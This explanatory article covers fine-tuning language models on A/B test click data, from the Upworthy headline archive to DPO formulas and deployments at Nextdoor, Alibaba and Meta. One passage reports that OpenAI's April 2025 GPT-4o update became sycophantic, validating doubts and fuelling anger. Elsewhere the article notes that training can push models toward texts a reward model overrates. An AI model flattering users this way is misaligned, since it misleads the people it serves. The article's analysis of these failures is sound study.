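# Training Language Models on A/B Test Results, and the Cost and Limits of Randomised Experiments as Training Data

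## What is an A/B test, and how can its result train a language model?

An A/B test is an experiment that shows different versions of something, called variants, to randomly chosen groups of people and compares the outcomes. Publishers, advertisers and software companies run A/B tests to choose headlines, advertisements and page designs. Some of them now also use the results to train language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting one word fragment after another. They want the models to write text that more people will click, open or act on.

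The American news site Upworthy tested its headlines this way from 2013 to 2015, and its records are now public. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) includes one test of two headlines for the same article. One headline offered a cartoon to anyone who knows somebody afraid of gay people. The other read "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay". Upworthy showed the cartoon headline 4,155 times and got 120 clicks, and showed the older-brother headline 4,080 times and got 41. Each showing of a text to one person is called an impression, and the click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. The CTR was 2.9% for the cartoon headline and 1.0% for the older-brother headline. If the two were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a million tests.

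Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, reconstructed Upworthy's testing procedure with the help of former staff. When a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one variant at random and built it into the page. The site ran one test at a time and counted each visitor once. Visitors saw the headline, often with a picture, before they saw the article, so the article's quality could not affect whether they clicked. Some variants appeared at the bottom of a page, where many visitors never looked, so an impression in these records means only that the site showed a headline on a visitor's page, and the visitor may not have read it.

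### Why the assignment has to be random

Upworthy's staff believed that their audience could change greatly from day to day. If an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans might make up most of that day's visitors and be gone the next. If the site had shown the cartoon headline on the first day and the older-brother headline on the second, the difference in clicks might have come from the change in visitors rather than the headlines. The celebrity article would be a confounder, which is something that affects both which text people saw and how they responded, and so creates a misleading correlation.

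Random assignment removes this problem because it splits visitors from the same crowd, at the same hours, between the two headlines. Both groups contain roughly equal proportions of the celebrity's fans and of people with any other trait, including traits that nobody recorded. The groups then differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow.

A fault at Upworthy shows what happens otherwise. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the software still drew variants at random, but a web cache, which stores ready-made pages so that a busy site doesn't have to build each one afresh, apparently served the same variant to everyone who arrived during a given stretch. *TEA-Time* (2026) gives the archive maintainers' estimate that the fault affected about 22% of all tests. The clicks from those months are real, but a difference between two variants may reflect the hour at which each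 went out, so researchers now usually leave the period out.

Even a sound test can attribute a difference in results only to the whole text, not to a single word in it. The test also requires everything else on the page to stay the same. Upworthy's editors sometimes changed the picture along with the headline, so Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compare only headlines that shared an article, a picture and an opening paragraph.

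A company that picks a headline from a confounded comparison may lose a few clicks, but a model trained on many such comparisons can repeat the error in the new texts it writes. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the example of a model that writes titles for holiday lettings. Past listings with the word "affordable" may have attracted more bookings because the properties were cheap. A model trained on those records may then put "affordable" in the title of a luxury riverside property. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, describe a more harmful case. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them well, so a model trained on the ratings may learn that some hateful text is good. A developer wants to know how people in general would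 respond to a text if they were given it, but records of self-chosen reading show only how the people who chose to read it responded.

### From a test result to a changed model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, from which it learns general patterns of language. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for a particular purpose. The simplest form of fine-tuning is supervised imitation, in which developers supply example texts and adjust the model until it produces similar ones. Meta did this for a tool that suggests new wordings to advertisers on Facebook. According to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), the examples came from a larger language model and later also from contractors, who rewrote existing advertisements under instructions such as "make clear" or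 "pose as a question". A model can learn the style of an advertisement from such examples, but not which of two well-made advertisements people click more, because the examples contain no comparison.

The result of an A/B test can become a preference pair, which is two texts for the same context with one marked as better. In the Upworthy case, the context is the article and the cartoon headline is marked as better. Developers who have thousands of such pairs can train a language model on them in two main ways.

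One way is to train a reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to give higher scores to the kind of text that won. The language model then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The reward model scores these texts in place of human readers, which keeps costs down. But it has learned only from texts that people wrote and tested, so its scores for very different texts may be worthless, and training for high scores can push the language model towards exactly those texts.

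Developers therefore keep the model close to the one it started from by subtracting a KL penalty from its score during training. The penalty is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it grows as the model's word choices move further from the original model's. Jiang and colleagues also needed a length penalty, because their model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

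The other way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the winning text in each pair more probable relative to the losing one. DPO also has a setting, called beta, that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. It takes less computing than reinforcement learning, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, has to generate and score new texts at every step. The next section covers the formulas and how a finished test becomes a pair or a score.

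### Annotators, rating buttons and experiments

Neither PPO nor DPO requires an A/B test. Most preference pairs for chatbots have come from paid annotators, who read two responses and say which is better. Developers call collecting these judgments and training a model on them reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators give considered opinions and can judge qualities that clicks don't measure, such as whether an answer is correct. But they are hired workers rather than the eventual readers, and they compare two texts as part of a job, whereas a visitor to a news site sees one headline and is free to ignore it.

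Lin and colleagues observe that crowdsourcing platforms commonly assign texts to annotators at random, so the data they collect also count as a randomised experiment. Annotation records what people say about a text, whereas an A/B test usually records what they do when they see it.

People's opinion of a headline can differ greatly from how often it is clicked. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier. The respondents did not do significantly better than guessing. Language models have a similar weakness when they are simply asked to pick the winner. Jung and An give the example of two headlines about Batman's mental health. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%. The other, which complained that nobody calls Batman crazy and ended with "What gives?", had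 a click rate of 0.27%. Both a small open model and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5 chose the second headline. Jung and An looked for a pair that both models got wrong, so the example illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. Over 2,892 pairs with clear winners, the small model was right 53.7% of the time when simply asked, and 86.5% after fine-tuning on clicks from earlier tests. Claude Opus 5.5, without that fine-tuning, was right 72.1% of the time.

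Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fall somewhere between opinion and behaviour. They come from people using the model for their own purposes, which is an advantage over annotators' ratings. But users choose whether to rate, and someone who quietly gives up on a bad answer leaves no rating. The buttons measure approval at the moment of reading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-down ratings as a useful sign that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

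The result of an experiment includes everyone assigned to it, even the large majority who do nothing. Jiang and colleagues think of each impression as a small piece of human feedback, so that thousands of Facebook users in effect rate every advertisement by clicking or not clicking. Each user contributes very little information, and only about clicking, and people can click on clickbait they dislike. Companies also usually want something other than clicks. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but that purchases are too rare to give a steady signal, so the researchers trained on clicks instead.

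The evidence on training with test results comes mostly from headlines, emails and advertisements, where a person reads a line or two and either acts or does not. The method may be harder to apply to general assistants, because a long conversation about a medical worry, for example, has no outcome that is so easy to count.

### Training on a result and choosing by it

Companies use test results to train the model that writes the texts, and also to train a separate model that only scores them. They can use the scores to filter drafts or choose which to test first. Ye and colleagues built a scorer that predicts the CTR of each headline. Its predictions serve as starting estimates for a bandit algorithm, a method that shifts traffic towards better variants while the experiment is still running. Both uses are training on outcomes, because the recorded clicks change a model's parameters.

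Companies also use the term A/B testing for comparing finished models to decide which to release. OpenAI gives a candidate for ChatGPT to a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company uses the results to decide whether to release the candidate, without changing the model itself. A company that makes many such choices will still move its products towards whatever the tests measure.

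Developers often train a model on test results and then run an A/B test on the finished model. Meta trained its advertising model, AdLlama, on the click rates of past advertisements that differed only in their text. These comparisons were not strict A/B tests, since Meta's delivery system favours the texts that perform best. Meta then ran a proper A/B test on the finished model, randomly assigning 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to the older imitation model. This test measured the effect of the training and supplied none of the training data.

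In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used user feedback to train the model and a separate A/B test to evaluate it before release. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals, and believes this helped make the model sycophantic, meaning eager to please, even by validating doubts or fuelling anger. The A/B test was positive, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test result and released the update, then began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started.

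### From predicted clicks to test data

Advertising researchers were the first to take this approach. In their survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) credit Hughes and colleagues with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning for advertisements in 2019. That system's reward was a click rate predicted by another model. In 2022 Wei and colleagues applied contrastive learning to pairs of better and worse advertisements from online A/B tests, which trains a model to tell the two apart and favour the better one. Han, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, proposed replacing the human preferences in RLHF with A/B test results, partly because annotators are expensive and a large internet company already has plenty of users. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on tests of email subject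 lines in 2024, and Meta reported its results with AdLlama in 2025.

By then, the supply of experiments had become a concern. Loghmani called randomised trials the gold standard for this kind of training, but described them as expensive, difficult to organise, limited in scope and often infeasible. A later workshop abstract of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* adds ethical challenges to the engineering and logistical ones. Most companies, meanwhile, already have years of non-randomised records of what they published and how people responded.

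## How is a finished test turned into a training signal?

Developers who train a model on test results want it to write texts that will do well with readers who haven't seen them yet. For headlines, this goal has an exact form. Take an article, let the model write a headline for it, show the headline to a randomly chosen visitor and record whether the visitor clicks. The average result over many articles, headlines and visitors is the quantity that training should raise:

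$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathrm{CTR}(x,y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The context $x$ is the model's input, here the article. The model $\pi$ gives every possible headline $y$ a probability, and $\mathrm{CTR}(x,y)$ is the share of all visitors who would click if the site showed them $y$. Lin and colleagues call this average the value function.

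*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula for a model that writes product titles on an Alibaba shopping platform. It then subtracts the CTR of the title that a person had already written for each product. This turns the problem into a comparison between two titles for the same product, which an A/B test can measure directly. The subtraction doesn't change which model is best, because the human title's CTR doesn't depend on what the model writes.

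A test measures the click-through rate only for the few texts in it. Upworthy's staff usually tried four or five headlines on an article, and a language model could write countless others. Random assignment makes the comparison between the tested headlines fair, but a new headline's click-through rate has to be estimated from its resemblance to them. The estimate is only as good as the model's representation of why some of those did better. The measured rates also come from the people who visited during the test, and later visitors may have different tastes.

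### The Upworthy Research Archive

The main public dataset for this kind of training is the Upworthy Research Archive, which Matias and colleagues compiled from the news site's testing system. It covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests, 150,817 variants and 538,272,878 impressions. Matias (2024) thinks it may still be the largest open archive of randomised trials in the social sciences. Each row describes one variant and gives its headline, a code for its picture, the article's opening sentence, and the numbers of impressions and clicks. According to Ye and colleagues, the average variant had 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, a CTR of 1.52%. The archive has no data on individual visitors, so a model trained on it can learn what attracted the audience as a whole but not what attracts a particular kind of reader.

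A model that writes headlines also needs the article as context, but the archive doesn't contain the full articles. For *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) collected them from the web. The paper describes fine-tuning on A/B tests as the standard way to fit a model to engagement.

The pictures are also missing, so Ye and colleagues removed every test that compared pictures. This left 17,681 tests of 77,245 headlines, with about 277 million impressions and 3.7 million clicks. Half of these tests compared exactly four headlines. Jung and An filtered individual variants instead of whole tests, so they could keep the headlines in a test that shared a picture and drop the rest. They also excluded the months of the caching fault, and ended up with 11,944 groups of comparable headlines.

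Upworthy's editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, without first calculating how many visitors they needed. Stopping a test while one headline is ahead tends to exaggerate its lead. Editors who disliked a result could start another test with adjusted headlines, so some headlines appear in several tests. Ye and colleagues removed these repeated headlines from their evaluation data, because a model could otherwise score well by remembering them.

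### Three headlines, three pairs

One test in the archive compared three headlines for an article about gas fracking in New York.

| Headline | Clicks | Impressions | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And…" | 34 | 2,734 | 1.24% |
| "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" | 19 | 2,639 | 0.72% |
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 15 | 2,675 | 0.56% |

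The impressions are worth checking before the clicks. The site picked each headline with equal probability, so the three impression counts should be close, and here they differ by no more than chance would explain. A larger imbalance would suggest that the assignment was not random. Matias reports that the archive's maintainers learned of the caching fault because a researcher noticed such imbalances in some of the tests.

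The three headlines form three pairs. For each pair, the table gives the difference in CTR, and then that difference measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two equally attractive headlines with this many impressions.

| Winner and loser | Difference in CTR (percentage points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
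| Yoko Ono over last chance | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Yoko Ono over five minutes | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Five minutes over last chance | 0.16 | 0.7 |

If the five-minutes and last-chance headlines were equally attractive, chance would still produce a difference of at least 0.7 standard errors almost half the time. If the top two headlines were equally attractive, chance would produce a difference as large as theirs, 1.9 standard errors, about one time in twenty. But in a list of preference pairs, all three rows look the same, with one headline marked as better and the other as worse. Close pairs like these are easy to find. Sudhir illustrates the archive with two headlines about the death penalty, one of which had a 38% higher CTR. That headline got 26 clicks in 2,974 impressions and the other got 19 in 3,017, a difference of only 1.1 standard errors.

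### Predicting the click rate of each text

A developer can skip the pairs and train a model to predict each headline's CTR. Researchers call these labels pointwise, because each text has a label of its own. Training adjusts the model's prediction $f(x,y)$ to make the total squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum \left(f(x,y)-\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{impressions}}\right)^2$$

For the fracking test, the three labels would be 0.0124, 0.0072 and 0.0056. Ye and colleagues trained their scorer this way, one headline at a time. Their predicted winner in each test was the headline with the highest predicted CTR.

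These labels are weak because a CTR depends on much more than the headline. The headline about older brothers from the previous section lost its test with a CTR of 1.0%, but two of the three fracking headlines had lower CTRs. A model trained on raw click rates would learn to prefer the brothers headline's wording to that of the other two, although no test compared them and the article may explain the whole difference. The season also matters. Loghmani found that Upworthy's average CTR rose and fell from month to month in almost the same pattern across three separate subsets of the data, so the variation was not random noise.

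Comparisons within one test avoid this problem. Jung and An write the CTR of a headline as

$$\mathrm{CTR}=\sigma\big(a+s(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term $a$ is the appeal of the article to the people who visited during the test, and $s(y)$ is the headline's own contribution. Two headlines in the same test share the same $a$, so it drops out when a developer subtracts one from the other. Topic, season and the day's traffic all cancel, and nobody has to measure them.

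These influences cancel out completely only if they help or harm all the headlines equally. If many fans of Yoko Ono had visited on the day of the fracking test, they would have raised the CTR of only one headline. The result would still have been right for that day's visitors, but training on the pair would push the model towards their taste when it writes headlines for everyone else.

Pointwise training can use the same remedy. Jung and An subtract each test's average from the labels before fitting a regression. The resulting model picked the better headline in 82.7% of their 2,892 evaluation pairs, compared with 85.5% for a model trained directly on pairs. Jiang and colleagues also found that training on pairs worked better for Facebook advertisements, because their pointwise model was worse at ranking similar texts. Ranking matters more here than predicting the exact click-through rate.

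Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, found the reverse for email subject lines at the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, where a pointwise model was right 66.9% of the time and the best pairwise model 65.0%. Their pointwise model read one subject line at a time, but it learned to predict "yes" or "no" for whether that line had won its comparison, rather than its raw click rate, so the labels already controlled for the appeal of the post. A model can therefore read one line at a time and still be protected against the effects of topic and season if its labels come from comparisons like these.

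### Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model gives each text a score $r(x,y)$. To build one, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally produces the probabilities of the next word, with a layer that produces a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to wins. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the text $y_w$ beats the text $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

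$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training makes the observed winners as probable as possible by reducing the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the Yoko Ono headline beat the five-minutes headline. Before training, the model might score the two equally, which gives the winner a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If training raises the Yoko Ono headline to one point above the other, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the model had wrongly put the five-minutes headline one point ahead, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction would be stronger.

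The calculation is the same for the five-minutes and last-chance headlines, although the evidence for that pair is much weaker. The loss also keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so a single pair sets no limit on how large the difference should become. When several annotators judge the same two texts, their disagreement can show that the texts are close, but a test reduces the responses of thousands of visitors to one label, and the closeness is lost unless the developer records it separately.

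### From scores to a model that writes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the next step to language models, which is to train the writing model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. PPO, now the usual algorithm, changes the model in small steps to keep training stable. With the KL penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

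Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose this training makes the model 20 times as likely to write a certain headline. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.3 points. The change is worthwhile only if the headline's score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

This objective resembles the target at the start of the section but replaces the CTR with the reward, which has different units. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably a text beats others for the same article, not how many more clicks it gets. A model can therefore raise its average reward by making likely narrow wins certain, which adds few clicks.

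DPO can do without the reward model because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows, the PPO objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

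$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term would be very hard to compute, because it involves every possible text. But it depends only on the context, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, just as the appeal of the article does. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

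$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

For the Yoko Ono and five-minutes pair, the loss again starts at 0.69, because the model has not yet changed. To lower the loss to 0.31, training must raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's about 7-fold with $\beta=0.5$, and about 22,000-fold with $\beta=0.1$. A small beta therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point. *From What Works to Why It Works* points out that beta limits only how far the model moves, not the direction.

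Chen and colleagues chose DPO because click data arrive late and are very noisy, which makes a separate reward model hard to train. DPO avoids the errors a reward model would add, but it still learns from the same noisy pairs.

Developers can also leave the writing model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several candidates, the reward model scores them, and the company serves the one with the highest score. Every text served is one the original model could have written, which makes this method safer than PPO but limits its gains. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the average score of the chosen subject line rose to 1.18 times its original level with two candidates and 1.42 times with five, and hardly increased after that. Some rise is inevitable, because the best of five scores is at least as high as the best of two. When Zeng and colleagues tried larger sets of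 candidates on real users, they saw no promising further gain, though a technical difference between the groups may have hidden one.

### Which pairs to keep and how much to trust them

The simplest way to handle close pairs is to discard them. For evaluation, Jung and An keep a pair only if its difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a difference of about two standard errors, and they use only the clearest pair from each test. In the fracking test, this rule would keep the Yoko Ono and last-chance pair and discard the other two. A third of the tests in their evaluation period had no pair that passed, so the rule loses those tests entirely. It also favours pairs in which luck widened the gap, so the remaining differences are on average larger than the true ones.

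Zeng and colleagues used a cruder filter. They dropped posts that they had sent fewer than 300 times, and posts whose two click rates were within about 10% of each other. All three fracking pairs would pass, because the winner's CTR is at least 28% higher in each. The 10% rule removes near-ties but offers little protection against chance, which easily produces large ratios when there are few clicks. Changing the threshold made little difference to their model's accuracy. They also considered dropping pairs with almost identical wording, but kept them because a pair that differs only in an emoji shows the emoji's effect very clearly.

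Setting a minimum number of impressions deals with chance more directly. Jiang and colleagues required 2,000 for each advertisement. Chen and colleagues tested how much traffic matters by training separate DPO models on products with different numbers of page views. The models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.9% when the training products had between 100 and 500 views, and to 57.6% when they had more. The evaluation used only high-traffic products, which may differ in kind from the others, so cleaner labels may not explain the whole improvement. Even 2,000 impressions yield only about 20 clicks at a CTR of 1%. A later section calculates how often tests of various sizes produce wrong labels.

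Developers can also keep every pair and give the doubtful ones less weight. Chen and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by two numbers. The first is the difference in CTR, divided by the largest difference for the same product and multiplied by 2.5, which would give the fracking pairs weights of 2.5, 1.9 and 0.6. The second measures confidence. The company showed the same titles to a parallel group of users, and this number is 1 if the same title won in both groups and 0.5 if it did not.

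Standard DPO produced titles that beat the human-written ones on 56.0% of products. Adding the confidence weights raised this to 58.5%, and adding the size weights raised it to 60.2%. The weights still leave a lot of noise in the training signal. Dividing by the largest difference gives every product at least one pair with the full size weight, even if all its differences are due to chance. When two titles are equally good, the accidental winner will also win in the parallel group about half the time.

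A more thorough solution is to train on the numbers instead of the winners. Jung and An tried two versions. One shows the model all the headlines from a test and trains it to match their shares of the total click rate, which in the fracking test are 49%, 29% and 22%. The other fits the formula with the article's appeal $a$ directly to the counts, by making the recorded clicks and non-clicks as probable as possible:

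$$\sum \big[c\log p+(n-c)\log(1-p)\big],\qquad p=\sigma\big(a+s(y)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the number of clicks and $n$ the number of impressions. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this formula stops pushing headlines' scores apart once they reach a definite gap. Fitted to the fracking test alone, it would put the Yoko Ono headline 0.55 points above the five-minutes headline, and the five-minutes headline 0.25 points above the last-chance one. Headlines with more impressions automatically count for more.

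The model trained on counts picked the better headline in 87.4% of the evaluation pairs, and the one trained on shares in 86.5%, a difference that chance could explain. When Jung and An kept the rest of the count method but reduced its data to wins and losses, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, more than chance would explain. Discarding the size of the gap therefore lowers accuracy slightly, at least for ranking headlines that people wrote and whose click rates clearly differ. The experiment doesn't show which kind of label would better train a model to write headlines.

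Tests with many variants need some care, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts. Three headlines make 3 pairs, five make 10, and the 17 headlines in Jung and An's largest group make 136. If a developer uses every pair, a few large tests can dominate the training. The pairs are also not independent evidence. If chance lowered the five-minutes headline's result in the fracking test, both of its pairs are affected.

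Chen and colleagues compare each machine-written title only with the human-written one, which keeps the number of pairs down. But the machine-written titles for a product then all share one baseline, so if the human title does badly by chance for a fortnight, several mediocre titles can count as winners. Showing the model the whole list, as in the training on shares, avoids counting the same chance result several times.

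A developer who divides the data into training and evaluation sets also has to keep all the headlines from one test in the same set. Otherwise the model might train on the Yoko Ono headline's win over one alternative and then be evaluated on predicting its win over the other. Jung and An kept each test in a single set and split the archive by date, training on tests from before October 2014 and evaluating on later ones. Splitting by date is closer to how a company would use the model.

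## What have companies achieved by training on click rates?

A model that ranks old headlines correctly may still write poor new ones, so a company can only find out whether the training worked by showing the model's texts to people. Several companies have done this since 2022 and published the results. Almost all the texts were advertisements or email subject lines, and in most cases the company's own researchers reported the test. Companies have little reason to publish failures, so the average attempt has probably gone worse than the published ones.

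The size of a gain also depends on what the new texts were compared with. Titles that busy merchants wrote are easier to beat than texts from a good language model that wasn't trained on clicks. Only a comparison with such a model shows what the click data added.

### Systems before 2025

*CREATER* (Wei, Yang et al., 2022) describes an Alibaba system that turned customer reviews into short advertisements. The model received a review and a word for the aspect to stress, such as "taste". To make the training data, professional editors wrote two advertisements for each of about 50,000 inputs, and Alibaba tested the two against each other online. The researchers removed advertisements with too few impressions or an implausibly high click-through rate, and pairs whose difference was not statistically significant. This left 43,985 pairs from 4,047 advertisers, or nearly nine in ten. That is a high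 proportion when both advertisements are competently written and about the same product, so Alibaba probably had heavy traffic for each pair or used a lenient threshold for significance.

The model had only 129 million parameters. It first learned from 1.47 million reviews by restoring phrases that the researchers had hidden. It then learned to imitate the editors' advertisements, losers as well as winners, with an extra term in the loss that favoured the winner. One version of this term was

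$$\max\big\{0,\;\gamma-\big[\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\big]\big\}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the winning text $y_w$ or the losing text $y_l$. With $\gamma=1$, the term pushes the two probabilities apart until the winner is about 2.7 times as likely as the loser, and then stops. Another version did slightly better. It worked on the model's internal representations of the texts, and moved the winner's closer to the review's than the loser's.

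The extra term had a weight of only 0.001 and raised the model's BLEU score from 53.7 to 54.6. BLEU measures, on a 100-point scale, how many word sequences the model's texts share with the winning advertisements. The model probably learned mostly how the editors write, rather than which of their texts did better.

Alibaba then ran a one-week online test with more than 12,000 advertisers and over ten million impressions. CREATER's texts had a 6.9% higher CTR than the advertisers' own, and each click cost the advertisers 6.1% less. An earlier method, which uses clicks to give better advertisements more weight in training, gained 4.5%. The online test included no model trained without clicks, so nobody can tell how much of the 6.9% came from learning from test results and how much from competent writing based on reviews.

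A clearly written subject line can get fewer clicks than one that breaks off mid-sentence. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor emails its users posts that may interest them, and used to take the first few words of the post as the subject line. For one post this produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", was more informative but got only 56% of the original line's click-through rate. Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line looked like a marketing phrase. The original may also have made people open the email to find out what the petition was for.

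When ChatGPT wrote Nextdoor's subject lines from scratch, sessions (visits to Nextdoor) fell by 6.5% compared with the old method. When Nextdoor prompted ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post instead, sessions fell by 2.8%. Nextdoor then trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons from these experiments and used it to choose between ChatGPT's line and the first words of the post. Sessions rose by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

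The reward model that achieved this was right on only 67% of pairs. The post's own words had won about 60% of the training comparisons, so a rule that always chose them would have done almost as well on this measure. The benefit came from the cases in which the reward model chose ChatGPT's line instead. It was right in 67% of those cases, and they included 37% of the posts for which ChatGPT's line was better. Out of 100 posts, it would choose ChatGPT's line for about 22 and be right about 15 of them. The other 78 would keep the old subject line, including most of the posts for which ChatGPT's line was worse.

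Nextdoor left ChatGPT unchanged and used the click data to train the model that selected from its output. Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a small version of GPT-3 on the winning subject lines. Their reward model scored the new lines at least as high as the post's first words in 84% of cases, compared with 45% for ChatGPT. But 72% of those successful lines were identical to the post's first words. Most of the winning examples had come from the old method, so the fine-tuned model had largely learned to copy it. Its average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, and Nextdoor did not deploy it.

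The deployed system kept producing randomised data. One group of users always received the post's first words and another always received ChatGPT's line, and every day Nextdoor compared their clicks with the reward model's predictions. If accuracy fell by more than 10%, the company retrained the reward model. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later overview of Nextdoor's work, explains that retraining is necessary because what people find engaging differs between social networks and changes over time, while a language model stays the same after training.

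In 2024, Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra fine-tuned the writing model itself on the results of email tests. On his CV, Lee calls the fine-tuned model a "policy improvement operator", roughly a model that takes what a company does now and returns something that works better. According to Loghmani, the fine-tuned models wrote subject lines with higher click-through rates than human-written ones. Loghmani's account is second-hand and gives no figures, so the gain can't be compared with Nextdoor's.

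### Meta's AdLlama

The largest published test of a language model trained on click rates is Meta's test of AdLlama. In November 2023, Meta released Text Generation, a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertisement. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the advertisement. Before AdLlama, the model behind the tool had learned only by imitation.

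Meta already had suitable data for a different kind of training. Before the tool existed, advertisers could enter several wordings of their own for one advertisement, and Meta's system would try them out. The wordings shared a picture, title and target audience, but the system did not divide traffic between them at random. From these human-written texts, Jiang and colleagues kept those in English with 100 to 1,000 characters and at least 2,000 impressions, and formed about 7 million preference pairs. The pairs came from Meta's normal business, while Alibaba had paid editors to write advertisements for its experiment.

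The reward model trained on these pairs picked the better text in about 57% of pairs held out of training. The researchers then used PPO to train the writing model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on the reward model's scores minus the KL and length penalties. The inputs were about 5.5 million human-written advertisements. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

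Jiang and colleagues also had to decide when to stop training, because the texts became repetitive or irrelevant if it went on too long. Clicks supplied the reward, but the team also tracked the model's progress with another reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts.

The test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave AdLlama to 17,217 American advertisers and the imitation model from which it had started to another 17,632. For each advertiser, Meta counted the impressions and clicks of all advertisements created in those weeks that were meant to get people to act, for example to buy something or install an app. It excluded advertisements meant only to make a brand known. The results include advertisers who ignored the suggestions. Including them keeps the comparison fair, since advertisers who like AI suggestions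 may differ from those who don't, but it means the figures measure the effect of offering the tool rather than of using its texts.

The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3% of impressions. If the training had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

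The 6.7% also depends on a statistical model that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget and several other traits. Without adjustment, the CTR was 3.04% in the control group and 3.44% in the AdLlama group, a relative difference of 13%. Other statistical models gave results similar to the 6.7%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AdLlama helped, but only weak evidence of how much, even with almost 35,000 advertisers.

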